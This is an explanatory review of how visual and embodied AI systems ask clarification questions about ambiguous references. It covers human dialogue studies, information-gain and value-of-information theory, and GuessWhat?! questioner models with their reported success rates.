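# Clarification questions for ambiguous references in visual and embodied AI: methods and evidence

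## What makes a reference ambiguous, and how a question can settle it

A listener asks a clarification question to find out what a speaker meant. In visual and embodied AI, the listener is a program that works from images or a robot's camera, and the speaker is usually a person who wants something found, described or fetched. People's requests often fit several things, and the program can then either guess which one the person meant or ask. Requests for directions or other help are different, because a robot that asks how to open a cupboard has already identified which cupboard the person meant.

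Suppose a kitchen holds four cups: a red one on the counter, a red one on the table, a green one on the counter and a white one on the table. A person who wants one of them says "bring me the cup". The cup they want is the referent, the particular object, place or action that a speaker has in mind. The words fit all four cups, so all four belong to the candidate set, the objects that could still be the referent. The other three cups are distractors. A description has referential ambiguity when it fits more than one candidate, so that nobody can identify the referent from the words and the scene alone. The same request would be clear in a kitchen with one cup. Testoni, Plank and Fernández (2024), in *RACQUET*, a dataset of ambiguous questions about images, trace most cases of referential ambiguity to the singular "the", which presupposes that there is only one such thing.

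Visual grounding means linking words to the thing they refer to in an image or scene. Most systems use single-pass prediction, choosing a referent from the first description and the visual input without being able to ask a question. If the four cups are equally likely, a single-pass system will bring the right one a quarter of the time. Better vision does not help, because even a system that recognises every cup perfectly will find four that match the description.

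The questioner is the system that must find the referent, and the answerer is the person or program that knows the referent and replies. Papers also call the answerer the oracle, the director or the user. Suppose there are four cups, two of them red and one green. "Is it red?" leaves two cups either way, and "Is it on the counter?" then leaves one. "Is it green?" ends the search on a yes but leaves three cups on a no. Researchers compare such questions by their expected information gain, the average drop in uncertainty about the referent. A person who hears "Is it red?" may reply "No, the white one", which gives more information than the question asked for. The same questioner can therefore look much better with a talkative answerer than with one that says only yes or no.

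Asking is one of several ways to respond to an ambiguous reference. Testoni and colleagues imagine two friends at a busy crossing with several buses in sight. One asks where "the bus" is headed. The other could ask which bus he means, list all the destinations, infer from what she knows about him that he means the vintage one, or pick any bus and read out its destination. An inference from shared knowledge is often right and requires nothing more from the speaker, so a listener who asks every time the words fit two objects would be tiresome.

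### Three sources of uncertainty

Words that fit several objects are the first source of uncertainty, and they are common in robot benchmarks. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) includes an instruction to move the bottle next to the plate when two similar bottles are visible. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) includes the question "What is on the white cabinet?" in a home with several white cabinets. Household speech is often vaguer, and *Take That for Me* (2025) deals with requests such as "Bring me that", which don't even name the kind of object. Differences in viewpoint can also make a reference ambiguous. *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection* (2026) counts phrases like "to the left of" as a type of referential ambiguity, since the cup on the robot's left may be on the user's right. In all these cases, the speaker knows which object they mean and can identify it in a few words.

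The second source of ambiguity is an incomplete view of the scene. For example, "the cup with the chip in the rim" may fit only one cup, but the robot can't tell which one if the chip faces away from it. Terminology for such cases varies. *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) uses "uncertainty" only for cases like a toy car outside the robot's view, and "ambiguity" only for expressions with two or more distinct interpretations.

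Liu and Yang (2026), in *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation*, tested what a robot should do about each kind of gap. They used Qwen3.7-Plus, a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and produces text. The model controlled an arm with a camera on its hand, and at each point it could look again, ask the user or select an object. They compared this system with two that could ask but not move the camera, and with one that selected an object immediately. All four systems tried each of nine tabletop scenes once, for 36 trials in total.

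In five scenes the right object was in view, but the detail that set it apart was hidden or too small to read, such as the volume number on one of two books with the same title. The moving camera found the right object in all five without a question, though in one scene it needed sixteen new views. The two fixed-camera systems also got all five right, with one question each. Immediate selection got two right. A question can therefore make up for a detail the system cannot see, but it gives the user a job that the camera could have done. A question could not help in two further scenes, where the requested medicine lay outside the first view. Both fixed-camera systems failed there because they could only choose among the boxes they had seen, while the moving camera found the medicine both times. One trial per system and scene shows that such cases exist, but gives little evidence of how common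 they are.

The third source of ambiguity is an unstated preference. In Liu and Yang's last two scenes, three boxes of medicine were visible and the user had not said which to fetch, which a system cannot work out by looking. All three systems that asked ended with the right box, but this was almost guaranteed, because the user's reply defined which box was right. Someone who says "bring me a cup" may also have no particular cup in mind and still dislike the green one.

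*AmbiK* (2025), a dataset of ambiguous kitchen tasks, sets different rules for when a model should ask a question, depending on the kind of information that is missing. A good model should always ask about personal preferences, because they vary unpredictably. It should mostly not ask when common sense supplies the answer. For example, people don't want a robot to ask whether to wash the vegetables before making a salad, and someone who prefers them unwashed can be expected to say so. Safety is a separate category because a wrong choice does more harm there and people more easily forgive an obvious question.

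Some faulty requests call for a statement from the robot rather than a question. If a person asks for the red mug when there isn't one, or says "open the window" when the window is already open, the good response in *The Yes-Man Syndrome* is to say so. A robot that can move should look around before reporting that a mug is missing, given what happened with the medicine.

The object can also be clear while the action is not. If the object is a dirty cup, "Put it away" could mean in the cupboard or in the dishwasher. *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection* calls this execution ambiguity and gives the example "deal with the cup", which could mean to set it upright, move it or throw it out. An instruction can also leave both the object and the action unclear. "Put it where it belongs", from *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, doesn't specify which object to move or where it should go, so asking "Which one?"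 would settle only which object to move.

### How people settle a reference

Much of the thinking behind these systems goes back to an experiment on human conversation. In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) argued that people in conversation work together to establish what the speaker is referring to. They objected to what they called the literary model of reference, in which a speaker produces a description as if for a distant reader and the listener only decodes it.

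Students worked in pairs, with an opaque screen between partners. Both partners had the same twelve cards, each showing an abstract figure from the Chinese puzzle game Tangram. One student, the director, had the cards in a target order, and the other, the matcher, had to rearrange a randomly ordered set to match. The two could talk as much as they liked. Eight pairs did this six times with the same figures in new orders, and misplaced only 2% of the cards.

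On the first round, directors used an average of 41 words and 3.7 turns per figure. By the sixth, they used 8 words and about one turn. One director first described a figure as a person who is ice skating, except with two arms sticking out in front, and ended up calling it "the ice skater". Matchers also asked for more description less often, with at least one request in 36% of card placements on the first round and 3% on the last.

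Practice might simply make people brisker, or they might need fewer words as fewer cards remain. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs could check the second explanation. Within the first round, the word count fell by 4.6 with each card placed, as one would expect if directors were telling each figure apart from a shrinking set. Within the sixth round, it fell by only 0.4 per card, although the set shrank just as fast. By then the pairs had agreed on names for the figures and no longer needed to tell each one from the rest. Those names had become part of their common ground, which is what two speakers take each other to know and to have agreed on.

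In the account that Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs drew from this, the speaker presents a description and the listener accepts it, often just by letting the conversation go on. A listener who cannot pick out one thing may ask "Which one?". Either of them can then correct, expand or replace the description, and the other can accept the new version. Both try to keep their joint effort low, so speakers who are under time pressure or unsure what the listener knows will offer a description they suspect is inadequate and leave the listener to say if it fails. On this view, "bring me the cup" need not be a mistake, because it may be the first move that takes the least effort for someone who expects to hear "Which one?" if the listener needs more.

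Everyday objects such as cups should need less talk than the figures in the experiment, because Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs chose figures that have no ready names. In a pilot with pictures of common animals, many directors said "the zebra" from the start. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, ran a typed version with pictures of baskets and found the same general pattern in human pairs, who grew more accurate while using fewer words and turns. Pairs that included an AI partner did not show this pattern.

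### The forms a clarification request takes

"Which one?" is only one of the ways in which people ask what someone meant. Purver (2004), in *The Theory and Use of Clarification Requests in Dialogue*, defined clarification requests broadly, as a device for asking about some feature of an utterance or of part of it, including its meaning and its form. The classification of them grew out of earlier work on recorded speech. Purver, Ginzburg and Healey (2001), in *On the Means for Clarification in Dialogue*, searched about 150,000 words of English conversation and found that such requests made up just under 3% of sentences. They sorted them into eight forms, which would look like this in reply to "bring me the cup":

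| Form | Example | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | "Pardon?" | 30.7% |
| Repeated fragment | "The cup?" | 29.1% |
| Explicit question | "Which cup do you mean?" | 13.6% |
| Short question with a question word | "Which one?" | 12.8% |
| Full repetition | "You want me to bring the cup?" | 5.3% |
| Filling a gap (after "bring me the, er...") | "Cup?" | 3.8% |
| Repetition with a question word | "Bring you what?" | 3.6% |
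| Repetition up to a gap | "Bring you the...?" | 0.5% |

The form of a clarification question does not determine what the asker wants to know. About 35% of the requests checked which words the speaker had uttered, and about 46% checked what the speaker was asking or asserting. Repeated fragments could do either, and could also ask what a word refers to. In one recorded exchange, a listener asked "Spunyarn?" and the speaker replied "Spunyarn, yes", but the listener did not know what spunyarn was and had to ask again. A robot that asks "The cup?" runs the same risk, because the natural answer is "yes", which does not tell it which of the four cups the speaker means.

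Explicit questions get a clear answer more often. In *Answering Clarification Questions*, Purver, Healey and colleagues (2003) returned to the same recordings and found no clear answer to 46% of the conventional requests and 43% of the repeated fragments, compared with 13% of the explicit questions. Some of the missing answers were probably nods, or replies that the transcribers could not make out. When there was an answer, it came in the next sentence 94% of the time.

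Purver also built some of this into CLARIE, a text-based dialogue program that could interpret a user's clarification requests and ask its own when a reference was unknown or ambiguous.

### Five steps, and how programs learn them

Asking well takes several abilities, and a system can have some without the others. In the kitchen they come in this order:

1. Notice the ambiguity. The program must register that four cups fit the words. If it settles on the nearest cup straight away, nothing later can help.
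2. Decide whether to ask. Looking again may be enough, or common ground may already point to one cup. Many tasks charge a question cost, a penalty for each question that stands for the user's time and effort.
3. Choose the question. "Is it red?" divides the cups evenly, while "Is it a cup?" is a waste of a turn.
4. Use the answer. After "yes" to "Is it red?", the green and white cups must drop out of the candidate set and stay out.
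5. Stop. With one cup left, any further question is a nuisance. With two left, another question is worth asking only if a wrong cup would cost more than the question.

*Clarify When Necessary* (2023), on text-only language models, similarly divides clarification into deciding whether to ask, producing the question and responding to the answer. It also points out that these parts are hard to judge separately, because a good answer is of little use after a bad question, and whether asking is worthwhile depends on what the program will do with the reply. According to Liu and Yang, robotics researchers first built robots that could ask at all, then worked on what to ask and, later, when to ask.

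The fourth step is easy to overlook. In one of Liu and Yang's medicine scenes, a fixed-camera system asked whether the user meant the object on the right with the colourful pattern. The user replied by naming the digestive tablets. The system repeated its question because it could only process a yes or a no. It still ended up with the right box, so its success rate (the share of trials that end with the right object found or the task done) did not suffer. A success rate alone can hide a failed step, and a low one does not show which step failed.

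Developers can teach these steps through supervised fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further to imitate example outputs, such as questions people wrote about ambiguous photographs. The model learns what a reasonable question looks like, but not necessarily which question will identify the right cup. Developers can also use reinforcement learning, which rewards outcomes and needs no examples of the right output. For instance, the model might earn a point for choosing the right cup and lose a fraction of a point for each question. It can discover questions that no example contained, but it can also learn to exploit whatever the answerer gives away.

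Whether a system can generate a clarification question also depends on the type of model. A VLM can generate a question as readily as it can describe a picture. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes images and text as input and outputs robot actions, so it can't generate questions unless its builders add that ability.

Reinforcement learning needs far more conversations than developers can pay people to hold, so they often turn to self-play, in which one program asks questions and another answers them. The answering program never gets bored and may understand questions that would baffle a person, so a high success rate in self-play shows only that the two programs work well together.

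## Theory: what a question is worth

Researchers measure the value of a clarification question mainly by how much uncertainty about the referent the answer will remove, or by how much the answer will improve the final choice. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), a paper on when language-model agents should ask for clarification, traces this work back to Lindley (1956) and Howard (1966). The two measures often rank the same question highest, but their rankings can differ even when the referent is one of only four cups.

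### Uncertainty in bits

The standard measure of uncertainty is entropy. If S is the referent and p(s) is the probability that it is candidate s, the entropy is

H[p(S)] = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

and its unit is the bit. Four equally likely cups have an entropy of 2 bits, which is also the number of yes-or-no questions needed to find one of them by repeated halving. A single remaining cup has an entropy of zero. If the person nearly always drinks from the white cup, so that it has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy is only 0.24 bits.

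The expected information gain of a question q is the entropy before asking minus the average entropy after hearing the answer a:

EIG(q) = H[p(S)] − E[H[p(S | q, a)]]

The average, E, weights each possible answer by its probability. "Is it red?" cuts the entropy from 2 bits to 1, a gain of 1 bit. "Is it the green cup?" ends the search a quarter of the time and otherwise leaves three cups, or 1.58 bits, so the average entropy afterwards is 1.19 bits and the gain is 0.81. No yes-or-no question can gain more than 1 bit, but "Which one?" gains 2 bits if the person's description fits only one cup.

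This gives researchers a way to grade questions without waiting to see how a conversation ends. Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025) did this in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, using a version of Battleship in which one player asks yes-or-no questions about hidden ships and a partner who sees the whole board answers. They translated each question into a short program and ran it on many possible boards to see how evenly it divided them. The expected gain was zero for 18.5% of Llama 4 Scout's questions and 14.6% of GPT-4o's, though both models have since been replaced.

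### From bits to reward

Information is useful to a robot only if it leads to a better choice. To compare questions on that basis, suppose the robot earns 1 point for the right cup, loses 1 for a wrong one and pays 0.1 for each question. Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026) use this scheme in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, a study of clarification in shopping dialogues. The average reward then depends only on accuracy and the number of questions:

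average reward = 2 × accuracy − 1 − 0.1 × average number of questions

Guessing immediately identifies the right cup a quarter of the time and earns −0.5 on average. Asking "Is it red?" and then "Is it on the counter?" always identifies the right cup and earns 0.8.

| Plan | Average questions | Accuracy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess at once | 0 | 25% | −0.5 |
| "Is it red?", then guess | 1 | 50% | −0.1 |
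| "Is it the green cup?", then guess | 1 | 50% | −0.1 |
| "Is it the green cup?", then if not "Is it red?", then guess | 1.75 | 75% | 0.325 |
| "Is it red?", then "Is it on the counter?" | 2 | 100% | 0.8 |

A question's value of information is the expected reward of the best choice after the answer, minus the expected reward of the best choice now. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses this value to decide when to stop asking. At each turn, the program calculates the value of every question it could ask and subtracts a penalty for asking. It asks the question with the highest result if that result is above zero, and otherwise makes its choice. In the kitchen example, "Is it red?" raises the expected reward from −0.5 to 0. This gain of 0.5 is larger than the penalty of 0.1, so the robot asks. "Is it on the counter?" then raises the expected reward from 0 to 1. After that,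 no question can raise it further, so the robot fetches the cup.

By this measure, "Is it the green cup?" is as good a first question as "Is it red?", since an immediate guess is right half the time after either. But if the robot may ask at most two questions, starting with "Is it the green cup?" earns at most 0.325, while starting with "Is it red?" earns 0.8. The limit causes most of that loss, because with a third question, starting with the green cup would earn 0.775. Counting bits identifies the better first question here, unlike the one-turn value, because entropy also reflects how much questioning remains.

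Measuring a question by the bits it gains can also overstate its worth. If the two red cups were identical and the person would be happy with either, finding out which one they had pictured would gain a bit but improve nothing. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters in text. Its program questioned a simulated user before answering ambiguous factual questions, such as who played Santa in a film that has several versions. With Llama 3.1 8B, the version that maximised reward reached its best score, 0.553 out of 1, with 5.6 questions on average. A version that maximised information gain asked up to nine questions and never scored above 0.540. Answering without asking any questions scored 0.495. The two versions differed little in answer quality, and the clearer benefit of maximising reward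 was that the user had fewer questions to answer.

A question's value, measured by reward, also depends on what the questioner already knows. If the white cup is 97% likely, guessing it earns 0.94 on average. Even a perfect answer could add only 0.06, which is less than the penalty for asking, so the robot should bring the white cup. Questions are worth more when mistakes are more serious. If a wrong choice lost 10 points, as it might with medicine, the same four-way guess would earn −7.25 on average and the first halving question would be worth 2.75.

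Asking a question is less valuable when the user can easily correct a mistake. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let the simulated user correct a wrong answer, their program asked 2.6 questions instead of 5.6 at its most generous setting. Bringing a cup can serve as a question, because the person may say "No, the white one". But this is a slow way for a robot to ask, and it doesn't help if the robot has already poured tea into the wrong cup.

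When asking carries no penalty, it cannot lower the expected reward of a questioner that uses the answers correctly, because the questioner can still make the choice it would have made without asking. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove this for questions that leave the available actions unchanged. So if a system is less accurate on average after such a conversation than before it, the problem is in its beliefs or in how it uses the answers.

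Rao and Daumé (2018) had earlier applied a similar idea to real questions in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*. They scored a question by imagining the likely answers to it:

value of q = Σ P(a | post, q) × U(post + a)

The post is a request for help on an online forum, and U is an estimate of how complete the post would be with answer a added. The paper compares "What version of Ubuntu do you have?" with a question that names one exact version. The second question resembles "Is it the green cup?", because answering "no" rules out only one of the possibilities. The formula ranks questions but includes no penalty for asking, so a program cannot use it alone to decide when to stop.

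Rao and Daumé collected 77,097 posts, each with a question someone had asked and its answer, and trained a neural network on about 61,700 of them. For 500 of the posts kept back for testing, the network ranked ten candidate questions, and pairs of experts marked the best one. The network's first choice matched at least one expert's choice 27.7% of the time, compared with 25.2% for a plain network given the same information and 17.5% for a random order. A network given no answers scored 21.9%, which suggests that considering the answer helps in choosing the question. The evidence for the formula itself is weaker, because the neural networks no longer differed significantly when they removed the originally asked question from the candidates. The experts also seldom agreed on a single best question, although they usually accepted each other's choices as reasonable.

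### When answers are sometimes wrong

All the calculations for the four cups have assumed correct answers. But people mishear questions, and one person's red is another's orange. Suppose that each answer is right 90% of the time. After a "yes" to "Is it red?", the red cups have a probability of 45% each and the other two still have 5% each. Grand and colleagues give the expected information gain for this case:

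EIG(q) = H_b(ε + (1 − 2ε)p) − H_b(ε)

Here p is the probability that the correct answer is yes, ε is the error rate and H_b(x) is the entropy of an event with probability x. For "Is it red?", p is 0.5 and ε is 0.1, which gives 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, so a 10% error rate loses almost half the information. With this error rate, the two-question plan finds the right cup only if both answers are right, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, and the average reward falls from 0.8 to 0.42.

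That error rate is realistic. The human players in the Battleship study gave the right answer 92.5% of the time, and at that rate a question that halves the candidates gains 0.62 bits.

The questioner therefore needs a model of how the answerer errs. Suppose a robot hears "yes" to both questions and assumes that answers are always right. It will rule out three cups, expect a reward of 0.8 and see no reason to check. If the person later says something that points to another cup, the robot cannot switch to it, because it has already set that cup's probability to zero. A robot that knows the error rate assigns a probability of 81% to the red cup on the counter, 9% to each cup that fits one answer, and 1% to the last cup. It can work out whether another question is worth asking, and later evidence can still change its choice.

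The kind of error matters as well as the rate. Someone who says "I don't know" one time in ten and is otherwise right provides 0.9 bits per halving question, compared with 0.53 for someone who is wrong one time in ten, because the questioner can see when an "I don't know" has taught it nothing. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested non-answers with a simulated user who met a fifth of the questions with replies such as "I don't remember exactly." Their method did not model such replies, but with two Llama 3.1 models it still gave the best answers of the methods compared when it had only one chance to answer.

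The answerer's error rate may also depend on the question. In the Battleship study, people were about equally accurate on simple questions and on questions that relied on earlier turns, such as whether "it" was longer than three tiles. Language models were much less accurate on questions that relied on earlier turns. A questioner that used one error rate for all questions would therefore overestimate the value of these questions when a language model was answering. Lee, Heo and Zhang (2018) built the questioner in *Answerer in Questioner's Mind* around a learned model of how the answerer responds.

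### Conversation as a decision under uncertainty

A robot that is unsure which cup someone meant may also be unsure what they said, or whether they were talking to it. Paek and Horvitz (2000), in *Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty*, treated these uncertainties as parts of one decision. Their system, Quartet, kept probabilities at four levels: whether the user was paying attention to the system, what words it had heard, what the user wanted, and whether the two were engaged in a shared task. It combined these to choose the action with the highest expected reward, which could be carrying out the request, asking the user to confirm it, asking for a repeat, or doing nothing.

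In one example, a visitor to an automated receptionist mentions a friend on the third floor and asks whether to call him, but the speech recogniser garbles the sentence. The receptionist's best guess, that the visitor wants directions, has a probability of only about one half. The camera shows that the visitor is looking at the receptionist, so the main uncertainty is about the words, and the receptionist asks the visitor to repeat them. In another example, a user keeps rejecting the system's guesses about what they want. After the third turn, the system stops asking for confirmation and tries to find out what is going wrong. These examples show how the method chooses among kinds of clarification request, but Paek and Horvitz did not report how often it chose well with real users.

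Later researchers described a whole conversation as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a standard model of planning when part of the situation is hidden. *Uncertainty as a Planning Signal* (2026) uses this approach for conversations with a goal, and credits it to Williams and Young (2007), among others. For the cups, the hidden part is the referent, the actions are asking a question or choosing a cup, and the answers are observations. The questioner's belief b is its current set of probabilities. The value of a belief, if the questioner plays perfectly from then on, is

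V(b) = max { R(b), max over q of [ −c + Σ P(a | q, b) V(b_a) ] }

R(b) is the expected reward of the best immediate choice, c is the penalty for asking a question, and b_a is the belief after answer a. V appears on both sides because a question's worth depends on what the questioner will do next, which may include asking more questions.

A person can solve this by hand for four cups and two questions. Grand and colleagues note that planning of this kind is PSPACE-hard in general, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Most programs therefore look only one step ahead, as if the choice had to follow the next answer. The stopping rule above uses this shortcut, and Paek and Horvitz used a similar one.

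A robot that looks only one step ahead can stop asking too soon. Suppose the robot has heard two answers, each 90% reliable, and gives the red cup on the counter a probability of 81%. It could ask, "Is it the red one on the counter?" A yes would raise the probability to 97%. A no would leave that cup tied with two others at 32% each, so no other cup would be a better guess. Averaged over both answers, a guess made right after the question would still be correct exactly 81% of the time. A one-step rule therefore assigns the question no value, although it gains 0.35 bits of information.

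A robot that planned further ahead could respond to a "no" by asking again about the colour and, if necessary, the position. It would find the right cup 93% of the time and score about 0.53 instead of 0.42. This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, but a person who calls an orange cup red will probably do so again, in which case repeating the question achieves little.

### What the theory takes for granted

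The calculations need a known question cost, well-calibrated beliefs and a complete candidate set. A real robot has none of these for certain.

A fixed penalty of 0.1 is a convenience, as Dong and colleagues acknowledge about their own fixed penalty. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* cites research on people at work which found that the harm from an interruption depends on when it comes. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues instead penalize words above a limit. *What Should I Ask?* (Shukla, Elmadjian and colleagues, 2019) trained a questioner on information gain minus a penalty that applied only to repeated questions. If the penalty is wrong, a questioner asks too much or too little, but users can complain and developers can adjust it.

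A system's beliefs are well calibrated if the things it considers 80% likely turn out to be true 80% of the time. With two cups left and a penalty of 0.1 per question, the robot should ask unless one cup is at least 95% likely. Suppose the person has said the cup is red, and the robot is 97% sure they mean the nearer red cup when the two red cups are actually equally likely. It will stop asking and get an average score of −0.1, when one more question would have raised that to 0.8. Some robot builders guard against such overconfidence with conformal prediction, which sets a confidence threshold from past cases.

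Dong and colleagues found signs that Gemini 2.5 Flash was poorly calibrated. They used the model to run their stopping rule on a mixture of animal-guessing and disease-diagnosis tasks, where a correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal guess. When each question deducted 0.05 from the score, the rule scored 5.01, compared with 3.65 for the best of the tuned alternatives. When each question deducted 0.20, it scored −0.96, while never asking would have scored 0. With accurate probabilities, the rule should do no worse on average than never asking, so the model's estimates of what its questions would achieve were probably too high. In a separate check, its probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals and less so for diseases.

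In a real scene, the assumption that the candidate set is complete is likely to fail first. The robot builds its list of candidates from what its camera has seen and its software has recognised, so a cup hidden behind the kettle is left out, and every probability depends on that list. If there is a 20% chance that the person means a cup the robot has not seen, the two-question plan is right at most 80% of the time and earns 0.4, even with perfect answers. The loss is about the same as when one answer in ten is wrong. More questions can make up for unreliable answers, but questions about the four visible cups can't identify a fifth that the robot hasn't seen. Liu and Yang's fixed-camera systems had this problem when the requested medicine was outside the camera's view.

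In *Ask When It Pays*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) study robots that search buildings for a particular object. They give the formula for expected information gain but say they cannot compute it directly, because nobody can observe the true probability that each object in a real scene is the target. Instead, they use human-written directions to estimate which kinds of information usually help, and set a penalty for each type of question accordingly. A robot can also reserve some probability for "none of these" and look around or ask an open question when that probability is high, but it must then estimate how likely it is to have missed the target.

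## Guessing games between trained programs

GuessWhat?! is a game in which one player tries to find an object in a photograph by asking the other player yes-or-no questions. De Vries, Pietquin and colleagues (2016) introduced it in *GuessWhat?!*, along with a large collection of games between people, and other researchers then trained their own programs to play it. The questioner has to identify the candidate objects in the picture, choose questions that divide them, and use the answers. Researchers score the programs on self-play, in which programs take both roles.

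### How people play

Both players see the same photograph. The game randomly assigns one object in it to the answerer, who may reply only "yes", "no" or "not applicable". "Not applicable" is for questions such as "Is he wearing glasses?" when the man's face is out of view. The questioner sees the list of candidate objects only when ready to guess, and then picks one. Each question carries a small penalty.

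De Vries and colleagues recruited players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They took the photographs from MS COCO, a public collection with outlines and labels for the objects, and used only pictures with three to twenty objects. New players had to complete ten games with fewer than four mistakes or disconnections before they could continue. More than 10,000 people played 155,280 games about 66,537 images. The paper gives the number of questions as 831,889 in its introduction and 821,889 in its statistics. Either figure works out to a little over five questions per game.

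The questioner found the object in 84.6% of the games and picked the wrong one in 8.4%. Players left the other 7.0% unfinished. Later papers usually put human performance at about 84%, which seems to count unfinished games as failures. People succeeded in 91% of finished games, which is the fairer target for programs because they always finish. Both figures slightly overstate human performance because the collection leaves out games that players lost while qualifying.

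People's success rate fell from 95% with three objects in the picture to about 70% with twenty. The number of questions rose faster than repeated halving would require, but more slowly than if players had named the objects one by one. De Vries and colleagues suggest that players asked more questions than halving requires because some like to go through the objects in turn, some overestimate how many candidates there are, and some use a last question to check their guess.

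### Three programs in place of two people

De Vries and colleagues trained three neural networks on these games, one to answer, one to guess and one to ask.

The answering program receives the question, the target's category (such as "cow") and its position in the picture, but not the picture itself. It got 21.5% of its answers wrong, and versions that also used the picture made more mistakes. It cannot see the target's colour, and Mazuecos, Testoni and colleagues (2020) found in *On the role of effective and referring questions in GuessWhat?!* that it correctly answered 94% of people's questions about the kind of object but only 63% of those about colour.

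The guessing program reads the finished conversation and compares it with the category and position of each candidate object. Given conversations between people, it picked the right object 61.3% of the time, compared with 90.8% for the people who had held those conversations and 17.1% for random guessing.

The asking program receives the picture and the conversation so far, then writes the next question one word at a time. After five questions, the guessing program chooses an object. The original paper reported that the three programs together found the right object in 46.8% of games. The researchers later corrected this to 40.8%, as Shekhar, Venkatesh and colleagues (2018) note in *Beyond task success*.

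### Training the questioner

The first question-asking program learned by imitation. Training raised the probability that it would produce the same words as the human questions in the training games, regardless of whether the questions led to the right object. The most likely next question may also be one that has already been answered. *End-to-end optimization of goal-driven and visually grounded dialogue systems* (Strub, de Vries and colleagues, 2017) shows a game in which an imitation-trained program asked "Is it a ball?" four times in a row and got "no" each time.

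Strub and colleagues therefore added reinforcement learning. They let an imitation-trained questioner play new games with the answering program, and gave it a reward of 1 if the guessing program then picked the right object and 0 if it did not. Each word counts as an action. After every batch of games, the training procedure adjusts the questioner in the direction of

Σ (r − b) ∇ log π(w | image, conversation so far)

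The sum runs over the words w in the games, π is the probability the questioner gave to each word, r is the reward, and b is the reward that a small extra network predicted at that point. If b is 0.4, a win makes the words of that game more likely with a weight of 0.6, and a loss makes them less likely with a weight of 0.4. The answering and guessing programs stay fixed. The questioner has to learn from people first, because a program that picked words at random from a vocabulary of nearly 5,000 would almost never produce a question.

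The success rate on new pictures rose from 38.0% to 52.3%. The paper reports these results as 45.0% and 62.0%, which are percentages of the human score of 84.4%. The researchers later revised the 52.3% figure up to as much as 58.4%, and Shekhar and colleagues got about 56% when they ran the published code. The questioner also learned to stop after 4.1 questions on average, although its reward included no penalty for asking questions. Strub and colleagues think it learned this because extra, uninformative questions made the guessing program less accurate.

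Shekhar and colleagues reached a similar score without reinforcement learning. They had the asking and guessing programs share one internal representation of the picture and the conversation, which raised the success rate of a questioner trained by imitation to 49.7% with eight questions. The system then played new games with the answering program. The guessing program learned from these games, while the asking program periodically went back to training on the human questions. This "cooperative learning" raised the success rate to 58.4%.

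A reward for winning credits every question in a won game about equally, including the useless ones. Shukla and colleagues tried to favor the useful ones with the information gain and repeat penalty described earlier. They estimated the gain from how much the guessing program's probabilities changed after each answer. When they used this gain alone as the reward for a won game, the questioner found only 51.6% of the objects in new pictures. It found 57.5% when they gave extra weight to questions that left most of the probability on a few objects, and 58.8% when they also cancelled the gain from repeated questions. Their best version kept the plain reward for winning, added these terms to the imitation objective, and reached 65.8%.

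In theory, a questioner that maximises information gain should not need a penalty for repeated questions, because a consistent answerer would give the same answer and add no information. The penalty helped because the guessing program's probabilities could still change after a repeat. This is the calibration problem again, since the questioner estimates information gain from its own probabilities, which may be wrong.

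Lee and colleagues did without a question-writing network in their main experiment. Their program, Answerer in Questioner's Mind, works as follows:

1. An object detector lists the objects in the picture, and the program gives each the same probability.
2. The program considers 200 questions that people asked in the training games. For each one, it uses its model of the answerer to predict the answer for every object, and from this it calculates the expected information gain.
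3. It asks the question with the highest gain.
4. It multiplies each object's probability by the predicted probability of the answer it received, rescales the results and returns to the second step.

With five questions per game, this program found the object 65.7% of the time. A version that differed only in choosing its questions at random from the human ones found it 42.5% of the time. This is good evidence that expected information gain picks useful questions when the program can predict the answers well. Filtering out questions that nearly always had the same answer as another question raised the program's score slightly, to 66.7%.

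Poor perception can quickly undo this advantage. Lee and colleagues also tested the method on 10,000 computer-made images, each with 16 coloured digits. The questions concerned how many digits had some property, so one misread digit could make an answer wrong. After six questions, the method nearly always found the right image if the answerer recognised every property correctly, but its success rate fell to 51% at an average recognition accuracy of 95%, and to 39% at 90%.

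Pang and Wang (2019), in *Visual Dialogue State Tracking for Question Generation*, combined a running belief about the objects with a network that writes its own questions. Their program starts by giving each of 36 regions of the picture an equal weight of 1/36, or 0.028. After every answer, it calculates how well each region fits the new question and answer, multiplies the old weights by the results and rescales them to add up to 1. In one game, the weight on a pizza fell from 0.028 to 0.003 after the answer "no" to "Is it food?". Regions with little weight contribute little to the input for the next question. A separate program makes the final guess.

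After reinforcement learning that rewarded only winning, this questioner found 67.7% of the objects in new pictures with up to eight questions. In five-question games, it found 64.4%, or 60.9% when Pang and Wang removed the step that updates the weights.

The next year, *Answer-Driven Visual State Estimator for Goal-Oriented Visual Dialogue* (2020) raised the score on new pictures to 71.3%. *Guessing State Tracking for Visual Dialogue* (2020) reports a higher success rate of 83.3%, close to the usual human figure, but on an easier test that used new target objects in pictures that had already appeared in training.

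| Questioner | Questions per game | Object found in new pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None (random guess) | 0 | 17.1% |
| Imitation, de Vries and colleagues | 5 | 40.8% |
| Reward for winning, Strub and colleagues, rerun by Shekhar and colleagues | 8 | 56.3% |
| Cooperative learning, Shekhar and colleagues | 8 | 58.4% |
| Reward for winning plus information terms, Shukla and colleagues | up to 8 | 65.8% |
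| Highest expected information gain, Lee and colleagues | 5 | 66.7% |
| Belief over objects, Pang and Wang | up to 8 | 67.7% |
| People, finished games | about 5 | 91% |

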